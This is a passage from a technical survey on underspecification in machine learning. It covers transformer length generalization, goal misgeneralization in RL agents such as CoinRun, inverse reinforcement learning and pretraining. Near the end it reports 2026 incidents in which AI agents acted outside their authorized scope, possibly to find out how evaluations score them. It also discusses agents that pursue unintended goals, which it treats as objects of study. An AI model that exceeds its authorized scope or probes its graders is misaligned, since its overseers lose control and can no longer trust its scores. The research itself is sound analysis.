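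Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained transformers on strings of a single length, between 4 and 30 bits, from ten sets of starting weights for each length. Small changes to the weights did more damage to networks trained on parity as the strings got longer. Networks trained on less sensitive tasks, such as finding the majority bit, were far more robust, and their robustness depended little on length. When networks learned parity on strings of 25 bits, their fragility rose sharply just as the training error fell to zero. The theorem covers only transformers without causal masking, in the limit of very long inputs, and it describes the error around a solution rather than the path of training.

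These experiments also show that transformers can learn parity at a fixed, short length. When a transformer trained on short strings fails on longer ones, the failure is a selection error, since the model class contains a function that is correct on both. Zhou and colleagues note that many transformers cannot fit the training data when the training strings are longer. In those cases, part of the failure is optimization error.

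### The shortest program that fits

Zhou and colleagues describe the inductive bias of transformers differently, conjecturing that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. RASP-L is a programming language suited to transformers, a restricted version of an earlier language, RASP. Each basic line of a program corresponds to at most one layer, and programs have no loops because the number of layers is fixed. Programs can compare positions or step to the next or previous one, but cannot do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving them.

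Counting from one number to another, for example, can be done by a short program that doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. At each step, the program finds the latest start marker, reads the two endpoints after it and looks at the last number written. If that number is the upper endpoint, the program stops. Otherwise, it adds one.

The conjecture predicts length generalization under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, which rules out misspecification. The task must have a short RASP-L program. The training data must be varied enough to exclude any shorter program that works only at the training lengths. Zhou and colleagues tested the conjecture on seven tasks with small transformers trained from scratch.

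| Task | Short RASP-L program known? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Yes | Nearly perfect at lengths up to 150 after training on lengths up to 60 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training on lengths up to 10 |
| Copying without repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training on lengths up to 40 |
| Sorting | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training on lengths up to 35 |
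| Copying with repeated symbols | No | Failed |
| Addition | No | No better than chance at 5 or more symbols beyond the training length |
| Parity | No | No better than chance at 5 or more symbols beyond the training length |

Even on the counting task, transformers did not generalize if all the training sequences had the same length.

The same bias can lead a transformer to the right function when several functions fit the training data. In another experiment, a transformer was trained to report whether all 20 bits of its input were 1, but the last five bits were 1 in every training example, so a function that ignored them would have fitted equally well. The transformer still reached 100 per cent accuracy on a test in which any 0 was among the last five bits. In RASP-L, one line is enough to search the whole input for a 0, and leaving out five positions would take extra code. A rival theory,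 that transformers learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data, wrongly predicts that the network will ignore the last five bits.

The conjecture is hard to refute, however. If a transformer fails on a task, there may be a shorter program that nobody has found, and RASP-L lacked the full formal definition needed to prove that a program does not exist. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions the link between short programs and easy learning, arguing that a large transformer with random weights probably mixes many computations together chaotically. A short program might then contribute too little to the mixture for training to pick it out.

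### A version that can be proved

Huang and colleagues replace RASP-L with a fully defined language, C-RASP, whose programs count the positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. For instance, a program for the majority task counts the 1s and the 0s and checks which count is larger. Programs can also look at nearby positions or use patterns that repeat at regular intervals, such as odd and even positions.

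Huang and colleagues then study an idealized learner that is given the right answer for every input of up to n/2 symbols and chooses a transformer for inputs of up to n symbols. The transformer must fit all these answers and have almost the lowest possible complexity, which increases with the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions. They prove that if a task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of up to n symbols once n is large enough. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and every wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so training on long enough inputs rules them all out.

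Parity has no C-RASP program, and the guarantee does not cover addition or copying arbitrary strings either. The proof for copying splits the input into two halves. In the transformers that the guarantee covers, all the information from the first half that is needed to process the second fits into a message whose length grows only logarithmically with the input length. Such a message can hold counts and averages, but describing an arbitrary million-bit string takes a million bits.

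Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize. They trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four had none. The transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the other four, including the very simple task of deciding whether the last symbol other than e is a b. The results on the algorithmic tasks also matched the theory.

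All of these tasks lie in TC⁰, so the known circuit-complexity limit does not explain why transformers failed on some of them. The researchers chose each network's size and training settings by checking performance on lengths up to 100, in effect using a stress test to reject some candidates. This slightly favored the networks, which makes their failures more convincing.

The parity failure counts as misspecification if the model class contains only algorithms of bounded complexity in Huang and colleagues' sense, because no single one of them computes parity at all lengths. If the class is instead everything a transformer can express, it includes Kozachinskiy and colleagues' four-layer network, which does compute parity, so the class is not misspecified.

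### How long must the training inputs be?

Huang and colleagues' theorem does not give the training length at which generalization begins. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) gives the first such lengths, for modified transformers with one or two layers. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate from the size of a C-RASP program how long the training inputs must be to identify it, even if the programs are limited to those that correspond to two-layer transformers. This holds even if the learner sees every input up to the chosen length and fits them all perfectly.

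The proof uses C-RASP programs that accept a string only if the counts of its different symbols solve a given polynomial equation. For example, the smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y above zero is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. Training strings shorter than about two billion symbols can't distinguish a program that accepts only strings encoding such a solution from one that rejects everything, because both programs reject all of them. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, so no algorithm can calculate in general how long a string might be needed to tell two such programs apart.

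This is an extreme case of underspecification, but it is not very worrying in practice, because a learner that learned the wrong program would make no mistakes until it was given a string of two billion symbols. The theorem is about the worst case among programs of a given size, and ordinary tasks may need much shorter training inputs.

If a transformer stores its numbers with fixed precision, as real ones do, there is a limit to how long training inputs must be to determine its behavior on all inputs. Yang and colleagues show that a length exponential in the size of the program is always enough, and sometimes necessary. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies such transformers without position encodings. Each behaves like a machine that can never return to a state it has left. It can therefore change state only a limited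 number of times, so two such transformers that agree on all strings up to a certain length agree on all strings.

This also means no such transformer can compute parity. When the machine reads a long run of 1s, it eventually stops changing state, after which it gives the same answer whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Parity is therefore a case of misspecification for transformers with fixed precision and no position encodings. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' network avoids the problem because it has position encodings, which can grow with the length of the input.

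Henry and colleagues also calculate how the length of the training strings trades off against their number. Suppose the alphabet has two symbols and ten moves are enough to reach a final state. Each random symbol then has at least a 1 in 2 chance of causing the next move. A training string of 10 symbols is guaranteed only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a final state, because all ten symbols must cause a move. With 20 symbols, the guaranteed chance is 59 per cent, so doubling the length cuts the number of strings that the bound requires by a factor of about 600. Doubling it again, to 40 symbols, cuts the number by a factor of less than two. In an experiment that tested transformers on strings five times as long as those in training, lengthening the training strings could also be much more efficient than adding more of them.

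Earlier results on addition fit this pattern. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Rodrigo Nogueira and others in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit numbers, could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones, but beyond a certain point more examples of the same length made little difference. If the smaller models had failed because their class was too small, one would expect a model 60 times as large to do better.

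### Writing down intermediate steps

Language models can write intermediate results in a scratchpad, or chain of thought, before they answer. The transformer runs once for every symbol it writes, and each new symbol becomes part of the input for the next run, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the problem. This makes permutation composition much easier, because the model can apply one shuffle at a time and write down the resulting order.

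A transformer can compute parity in one pass, but writing out the steps also makes this task easier, because the model only has to combine the next bit with the parity so far. Each result then depends on two bits instead of n. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded for any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do. In their experiment, parity networks that wrote down each intermediate result were robust to small changes in their weights even at lengths around 300.

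Zhou and colleagues labeled each bit with a letter and had the transformer write the label of each 1 along with the parity so far. Some of the transformers trained this way on up to 30 bits, and all of those trained on up to 40, were perfect at 50 bits.

Written steps can fix both misspecification and underspecification, so an improvement from using them does not show which one caused the failure. They increase what the network can compute and also replace a function that is hard to find with one that is easy to find. Telling the two explanations apart requires either a proof that the network cannot do the task in a single pass or a set of weights with which it can. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) offers a related remedy without written steps. The network repeats the same layers more often on harder problems, and training supervises only the final answer. This improved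 length generalization over the baseline methods.

Some failures remain when transformers write out intermediate steps, and these are more informative. The steps don't fix untrained position encodings, and they worsen the problem by lengthening the text. They also don't help a model find the right symbol in a long input, which is why Zhou and colleagues added labels. Badly chosen steps can even make generalization worse. Transformers generalized well when they had to name the most frequent symbol in a string directly, but did worse with a scratchpad that required them to sort the symbols first. Another scratchpad, which needed no sorting, also reduced performance.

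### Four tasks compared

Zhou and colleagues separated two reasons why transformers fail to add numbers longer than those in training. First, the transformer has to find the matching digits of the two numbers. Labelling each digit's place solves this, so that 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7. Second, a carry can pass through many digits, as in 381 + 619, but rarely does in random sums. A carry from the right affects the next carry only if the two digits at that place add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A digit of the answer therefore depends on digits more than five places to its right only about once in 100,000 cases, so a program that ignores such distant digits fits random training sums almost perfectly.

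With labels, transformers generalized to longer random sums but failed on sums with longer carries than any in training. Either of two changes fixed this. The first was to write the answer from right to left, which lets the model work out each carry from the digit it has just written. With this change, most runs were perfect on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries once training included numbers of more than 40 digits. The second was to keep the usual order but train on sums with a balanced mix of carry lengths. Since better data solved the problem without a change in architecture or answer format, this part of the failure was underspecification.

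How a transformer can copy a string depends on whether its symbols repeat. If they don't, the transformer can find the symbol it has just written in the original string and write the one that follows. In the string "abaab", however, either a or b can follow an a, so the transformer has to keep track of positions. Huang and colleagues note that transformers can easily copy long strings, but when trained on short strings, they often fail to copy longer ones with repeated parts.

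| Task | Can a transformer do it in the usual form? | Main type of failure | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Yes, at every length, with enough layers and suitable position encodings | Selection error, and optimization error on longer training strings | Written steps |
| Addition | Yes, by a long program, if the digits have labels | Underspecification by sums with short carries | Labels, with reversed answers or more long carries in training |
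| Copying with repeated symbols | Yes at a given length, but not with bounded complexity at all lengths | Selection error: what training finds is tied to the training lengths | Avoiding repeats |
| Composing permutations of five objects | Probably not on very long lists | Misspecification on very long lists, but possibly selection error on shorter ones | Written steps |

Parity is a form of permutation composition. If each 1 in the string swaps two objects and each 0 leaves them alone, the objects end up in their original order exactly when the number of 1s is even. Circuits of fixed depth can compose permutations of up to four objects, but probably cannot do so for five or more. Adding objects can therefore change the task from one whose solution training fails to find to one that probably no fixed set of weights can do at every length.

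## Agents that pursue the wrong goal in a new setting

An agent in a new setting can fail through goal misgeneralization, in which it uses its skills to pursue an unintended goal even though its training reward was correct. This looks like underspecification, because when the intended and unintended goals coincide in training, an agent earns the same reward for pursuing either one.

### The coin and the end of the level

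The standard experiments are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues. They include CoinRun, the coin game described at the beginning, in which an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, whichever random seed they were trained with.

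The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often such an agent would miss it. The agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than that, which might mean they had learned something about the coin. But *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, points out that such a small advantage could come just from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

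Each agent has a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation, and an actor, which chooses the actions. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor continued through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The actor had learned to go right, and the critic had learned to value the wall. They learned these different wrong goals from the same data, which is good evidence that the data did not determine the goal.

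### Cheese, gems and keys

In a second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. It still relied on location when the cheese was placed anywhere in a small region around the corner during training, and stopped only once the region was quite large. This is understandable, because a mouse that heads for the corner and then looks for cheese nearby would earn the full reward in training.

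In another maze, with no misleading location, the agent learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. "Yellow things" and "lines" fit the training data equally well, so this choice is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to find lines.

In the third game, the agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with one. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of them were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys may be easier to learn than opening chests because it happens more often. The inductive bias of training would then favour the wrong goal, even though the agent is rewarded only for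 opening chests.

### When a failure counts as goal misgeneralization

An agent that breaks down in a new setting is not necessarily pursuing the wrong goal. For example, Langosco and colleagues describe a CoinRun agent that fails when they change the contrast of its input images. To distinguish such failures formally from goal misgeneralization, they compare two explanations of an agent's path. The agent may be pursuing some reward, or it may be following fixed rules for reacting to what is in front of it. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward and the reward-seeking explanation fits its path better. In a simple grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, but only 0.07 for a mostly random path.

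Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or prompting would be enough to make it do the task well. This requirement largely excludes misspecification, because if no choice of weights would let the network achieve the intended goal in the new setting, the failure is one of capability.

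In one of their examples, an agent on a grid collects apples for reward and loses reward when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no reward. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always around, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After this agent had destroyed the monsters, it continued to collect shields, which left it with fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

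The other example was not designed to produce the failure. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, a partner sometimes visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. Shah and colleagues then introduced a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent still followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its input included the negative rewards it was receiving. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This was a failure of capability, and it did much less damage.

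### Could the agent see the coin, and did the reward favour it?

Such failures have two rival explanations. The agent may be unable to perceive the intended feature, or the training reward may have favoured the wrong goal.

Training the same architecture on levels where only the coin's position predicts reward tests whether the network can perceive the coin. If the agent still runs past the coin after long training, the hypothesis class may be too small. The result from training with the coin moved in 2 per cent of levels makes this very unlikely for CoinRun. A particular trained agent might still have no usable internal representation of the coin, just as the small networks never learned to recognize cars and trucks because the digit was enough to classify the image. Such a gap would result from training rather than from a limit on what the architecture can express.

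Whether the reward favoured the proxy (the unintended goal) depends on what each policy would have earned in training. In CoinRun, a policy that goes for the coin cannot earn less than one that goes for the wall, because only the coin gives a reward. The comparison is harder with human feedback. Shah and colleagues report that InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If training included few harmful questions, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" would have earned similar rewards. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy.

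The failure is reward misspecification if the ratings for harmful questions mostly favoured informative answers, and goal misgeneralization if they mostly favoured refusals but were too few to affect training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that both can happen in the same system.

### Training where the agent does worst

If the training levels that separate the two goals are rare, a policy with the wrong goal loses little average reward by failing in them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalises this. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can lead to bad behaviour, and let the total reward in each level lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is still optimal in the other levels, so its average reward is at most α below the maximum.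 If α is no larger than the margin ε allowed in training, this policy is in the near-optimal set.

Their remedy is to minimize regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent earns there. An adversary repeatedly selects the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If 1 per cent of mazes have the cheese away from its usual corner, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average under ordinary training. Against the adversary, it would meet only the mazes in which it fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its reward is within ε of the maximum for any mixture of the same levels. (This holds when the agent can observe the whole level. With partial observation, the guarantee is slightly weaker.)

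Researchers tested agents in three grid games. In the first, cheese is usually in a corner; in the second, it is usually on a dish; and the third has keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents kept learning the wrong goal in the first and third games until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the intended one, but 1 per cent was enough in the second. Underspecification does not fully explain these failures, because an agent that ignores the cheese in 5 per cent of levels can lose up to 0.05 of its reward, which better optimization would recover.

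In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded with a share of 1 per cent. The strongest version, which could edit levels as well as select them and was given the best possible reward in each, succeeded in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 per cent. But calculating that reward required solving each maze with a separate algorithm, which is rarely possible in more complicated environments. In the keys and chests game, the method did worse than ordinary training when it instead estimated the best possible reward from the agent's past results. The agent had rarely done well in levels with few chests, so the estimates were too low and the adversary overlooked those levels.

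If none of the original levels separates the goals, the adversary can succeed only if its edits can create levels that do. The method also needs a reward that is correct in these unusual levels. It can therefore find informative data within a known range of environments, but it does not help with situations that the simulator cannot produce.

### Keeping several candidate goals

Agents can also postpone choosing between goals. In *Learning Transferable Sub-Goals by Hypothesizing Generalizing Features*, De Mello Koch, Bagaria and colleagues study an agent that has reached a sub-goal in one place and must recognize it elsewhere. For example, if the agent opened a cupboard and found a red ball, the sub-goal could have been opening the cupboard or finding the ball. They train several classifiers on the same labelled examples while rewarding disagreement on unlabelled ones, so that each classifier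 relies on different features. The agent learns a separate skill for each candidate sub-goal, and the rewards it earns in the new task show which skills are useful.

One test of the classifiers used *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game whose rooms look very different from one another. After seeing one set of ladders, the best classifier in each group recognized the foot of other ladders with about 70 per cent accuracy, roughly 20 percentage points better than a single network. In a second game, an agent had to pick the right one of three keys to open a door. With three candidate classifiers for each of five sub-goals, it learned to reach the exit consistently, while two standard agents failed. But the standard agents had no sub-goals, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of several candidates.

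The approach requires some reward, or at least unlabelled data, from the new setting. *CoinRun* uses unlabelled data. Its agent kept learning in levels with moved coins, without any reward information, and the paper reports that the agent went for the coin. Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask a person whenever its candidates disagree. They warn that it might then be too cautious, because with enough candidates some will nearly always disagree.

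### Goals left over from earlier training

An agent's choice of goal is not random, even when the reward leaves it open. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, 12 on a single goal and 96 on one goal followed by another. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first. A single score for each object predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of pairs left out of the fitting, although nothing in training required such consistency.

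Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues found that colour mattered more with the yellow gem, so such preferences seem to depend on details of the environment or the training.

Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, and each stage of training raises the values of the goal's features equally until they total 1. An agent trained to find a red cross ends with values of 0.5 for red and 0.5 for cross. If it then trains on a black cross, that object already has a value of 0.5, so black and cross gain only 0.25 each. The black cross is now worth 1, but the red cross is worth 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, so the agent would prefer its old goal to its latest one.

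The full model allows features to differ in how easily agents learn them. It predicted the agents' choices well, even when the researchers fitted it only to agents trained in one stage and tested it on agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably matters less than the example suggests. The experiments also used only one architecture and one random seed for each training sequence.

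### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour. A developer faces this problem when trying to work out an agent's goal by watching it in training. Researchers distinguish partial identifiability, where many rewards explain the behaviour equally well, from misspecification, where the assumed link between reward and behaviour is wrong.

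Partial identifiability corresponds to underspecification. Langosco and colleagues draw on earlier work by Amin and Singh, who divide partial identifiability into two kinds. In the first, two rewards lead to the same choices in every situation, as a reward and its double do, and this ambiguity is usually harmless. In the second, the rewards lead to the same behaviour only in the situations observed so far. Rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the wall are of this second kind, and a single level with a moved coin would distinguish them.

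Misspecification concerns the model of behaviour, such as the assumption that people always choose the best option, or that they choose better options more often. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the standard models are wrong in most applications, and set out to determine exactly which departures each model can tolerate before it leads to a wrong reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends this to the size of the error and concludes that even very mild misspecification can make the inferred reward badly wrong. One source of such errors is a wrong value for the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each day of delay.

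For example, suppose a person's discount factor is 0.98 a day and they value a holiday five times as much as a treat. If the holiday is 200 days away, it is worth 5 × 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.088 treats, to them today. An observer learns this figure from their choices but assumes a discount factor of 0.99. The observer calculates that the holiday itself is worth 0.088/0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.66 treats, and wrongly concludes that the person values a holiday less than a treat. More observations of the same choice would only make the observer more certain of this conclusion.

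Choices about a holiday 100 days away would reveal the mistake, because the observer would then infer a value of about 1.8 treats instead of 0.66. This resembles Halbert White's check for misspecification, in which a model that doesn't include the true distribution produces different estimates from different parts of the data. With partial identifiability, each candidate reward fits all the existing observations, so such a check would find no inconsistency.

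*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the two problems together, and reducing one can worsen the other. Researchers have tried to make models of behaviour more realistic by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data, but a more flexible model can explain the same behaviour in more ways. For example, someone who never uses a gym membership may dislike exercise, or may want to exercise but keep putting it off. If the model allows for procrastination, the unused membership alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

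### Wrong goals and wrong beliefs in language-model agents

An agent can also do the wrong thing because it has false beliefs about its situation. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that choose their own targets and then plan how to reach them. If such an agent is wrong about which targets it can reach, it may choose bad targets and fail to reach good ones. An observer may then be unable to tell from its behaviour alone whether its goal or its beliefs caused the failure.

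An agent with correct beliefs can still pursue the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two objectives that have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge sharply in some other situation. It proves that a capable agent with a correct model of the world can pursue the unintended objective, behave optimally throughout training, and then do very badly by the intended objective in the other situation. Realizability holds for such an agent's model of the environment, and its failure comes entirely from its goal. The proof shows that such an agent is possible, but not how likely training is to produce it.

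Language models can show a similar pattern without any change to their weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown quantities before evaluating an expression. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher asked for the value of 6 before giving the correct answer. It could do the arithmetic, but all ten examples also fitted the rule "ask at least one question first".

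For agents that carry out longer tasks, one way to tell a wrong goal from a wrong belief is to correct the agent's information and see whether its behaviour changes. *LHAW* (2026) provides material for this test. It takes a complete set of instructions and removes a detail that affects the outcome, or replaces it with something vague such as "the file". The remaining text still reads naturally, so an agent may assume a wrong value instead of asking. If the agent succeeds with the full instructions and fails without the detail, the likely cause is a wrong belief about the task. An agent with a wrong goal would probably keep pursuing it after receiving the missing detail, much as the agent in the sphere game kept following the bad partner despite negative rewards.

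In several incidents in 2026, agents built by leading AI companies acted outside the scope their developers had authorized. If an agent did this mainly to find out how an evaluation scores its work, that would suggest a wrong goal more than a simple misunderstanding of the task, but it would not show how the goal arose. If out-of-scope attempts earned higher scores in training than in-scope ones, the reward favoured the behaviour. If both earned the same, or if training never included an opportunity to go out of scope, the failure would be closer to the one in CoinRun.

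## Does large-scale pretraining settle the ambiguity?

A small task dataset often doesn't determine which of several features its designers intended a network to use. Pretraining on a broad collection of text or images changes which features the network prefers, but it has not removed the ambiguity, since pretrained networks such as BiT and BERT still differ between runs on stress tests. On the optimistic view, pretraining settles the choice in advance by providing an inductive bias that the task data cannot, so underspecification should decrease with more pretraining.

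### Features that are cheap to extract

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about BERT. Classifiers can identify who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Yet fine-tuned BERT relied on the word-overlap shortcut described earlier, even though 10 per cent of the training examples with such overlap contradicted it.

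They hypothesize that a fine-tuned network's use of a feature depends on how easy the feature is to extract and on how much evidence the task data give against competing features. To measure extractability, they train a classifier to detect the feature in one block of examples and test its predictions on a second block. They then train it on both blocks and test it on a third, and so on. The total log loss on these predictions, in bits, is the feature's description length, which is shorter for features the classifier learns quickly.

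The first test used a small network without pretraining, which classified lists of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of a 2. At first, all 200,000 training lists had either both the shortcut and the intended feature or neither. The researchers then replaced some of them with lists that had the shortcut alone. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, its description length was about 290 bits, slightly less than the shortcut's, and 200 such lists were enough for the network to ignore the shortcut. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched, its description length was about 398,000 bits, and the network kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the training lists had the shortcut alone.

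Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, with models including BERT and T5. Extractability resembles the availability that Hermann and colleagues varied by changing a feature's scale, but pretraining determines how extractable a feature is. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models that learn from rewards.

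### How much text it takes

A network may be able to extract a feature long before it relies on that feature over others. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained copies of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They then fine-tuned these models, along with the published RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words, on 20 ambiguous tasks. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". Each test sentence had only one of these properties, which showed whether a model had learned the grammatical rule or the surface rule.

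As a control, the researchers fine-tuned each model on one feature at a time, with no competing feature. Most models learned most features. The exceptions were two of the four grammatical features, which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly. But on the ambiguous tasks, only the published RoBERTa followed grammatical rules with any regularity, and even it often followed the surface rule.

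The researchers then replaced a small share of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of such sentences at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1%, if at all |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already won in many tasks with none |

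The models could learn all four grammatical features after about 100 million words, but needed more than ten times as much text to prefer them. Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for some of the smaller collections of text, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the amount of text. The preference also varied between pairs of features. Most models ignored sentence length even without examples that separated the two features, but they strongly preferred rules about capital letters.

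### Working out the task from a prompt

Large language models can also infer a task from a prompt, without changing their weights. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) tested this with sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The model had to infer which of the two features determined the answer, then respond X or Y accordingly.

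When the prompt gave one example of each answer and did not say which feature mattered, people and many of the models scored about 50 per cent. If both features are equally natural, more pretraining cannot improve on that, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes them. But people got every answer right when the hidden feature was negation, apparently because they expect "not" to matter. The models did not show this bias.

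When the instruction named the feature, people were almost perfect and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close. Those models were large and had been trained on human feedback. A model with 175 billion parameters but without that training did much worse, so size alone was not enough. Smaller models trained on human feedback also did much worse.

Further examples can replace the instruction. If the two features vary independently, the first labelled example leaves one candidate rule for each feature, and each later example eliminates one of them with probability 1/2. After five examples, the task remains ambiguous with probability 1/16. text-davinci-002 learned from such examples better than people did, but all the models did much worse than an ideal Bayesian learner.

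Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the scores are out of date, but a result about training is more likely to last. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary language models on ambiguous prompts whose later examples showed which feature was meant. This greatly improved the models on ambiguous tasks they had not seen, while fine-tuning on unambiguous tasks did not. The ability to resolve ambiguity therefore seems to depend partly on training with ambiguous data.

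### Where better starting weights cannot help

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) shows that pretraining helps with some distribution shifts and not with others. The paper's theorem covers a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The classifier's final weights are the sum of a part determined by the task data alone and the part of the starting weights that lies in directions orthogonal to every training input. Pretraining affects only the starting weights, so it can change the classifier's behaviour only on inputs that differ from the training data in those directions.

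The two-feature learner works the same way, because gradient descent preserves the difference between its weights. If pretraining on an earlier task has set the weights to 1 and 0, they stay there, and the learner is right in deployment. Pretraining cannot help in this way under structural conflict. In the linear example where x₂ is a noisy copy of the label, training ends at (x₁ + 10x₂)/11 from any starting weights.

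The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum. If some classifier gets every training example right, the loss has no minimum and the influence of the starting weights eventually fades, but fine-tuning usually stops long before then.

To test the idea on deep networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. If 90 per cent of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90 per cent of the dogs are outdoors, and deployment reverses these shares, the shift is in-support, because training already included every combination of animal and setting. A shift from daytime photographs in training to night-time photographs in deployment is out-of-support.

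They built two in-support and two out-of-support shifts from ImageNet. For the in-support shifts, they either tinted half the training images to match their labels and made all the tints random in deployment, or made rare classes common and common ones rare. For the out-of-support shifts, they turned the deployment images upside down or added tints that were absent from training. On the out-of-support shifts, pretrained models' accuracy was substantially above the line that networks trained from scratch follow, but on the in-support shifts it was close to that line.

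The results on existing datasets were similar. Some of the 55 pretrained models did much better on sketches than the line predicts. But on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs that closely resembles the original ImageNet, none exceeded the line's prediction by more than 1.8 percentage points. The largest of these models had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs.

Their last experiment suggests how to use pretraining when the task data are biased. In CelebA, 24 per cent of the women are blond but only 2 per cent of the men, and fine-tuning a pretrained model on the whole dataset hardly improved its accuracy in the worst group beyond the line. They then fine-tuned the same model on just 64 images. Half were photographs of women, and the other half were copies edited to change only the hair colour. The resulting model had high accuracy both overall and in the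 worst group. Networks trained from scratch needed many more such images to reach comparable accuracy, partly because they were worse at applying a rule learned from women to men.

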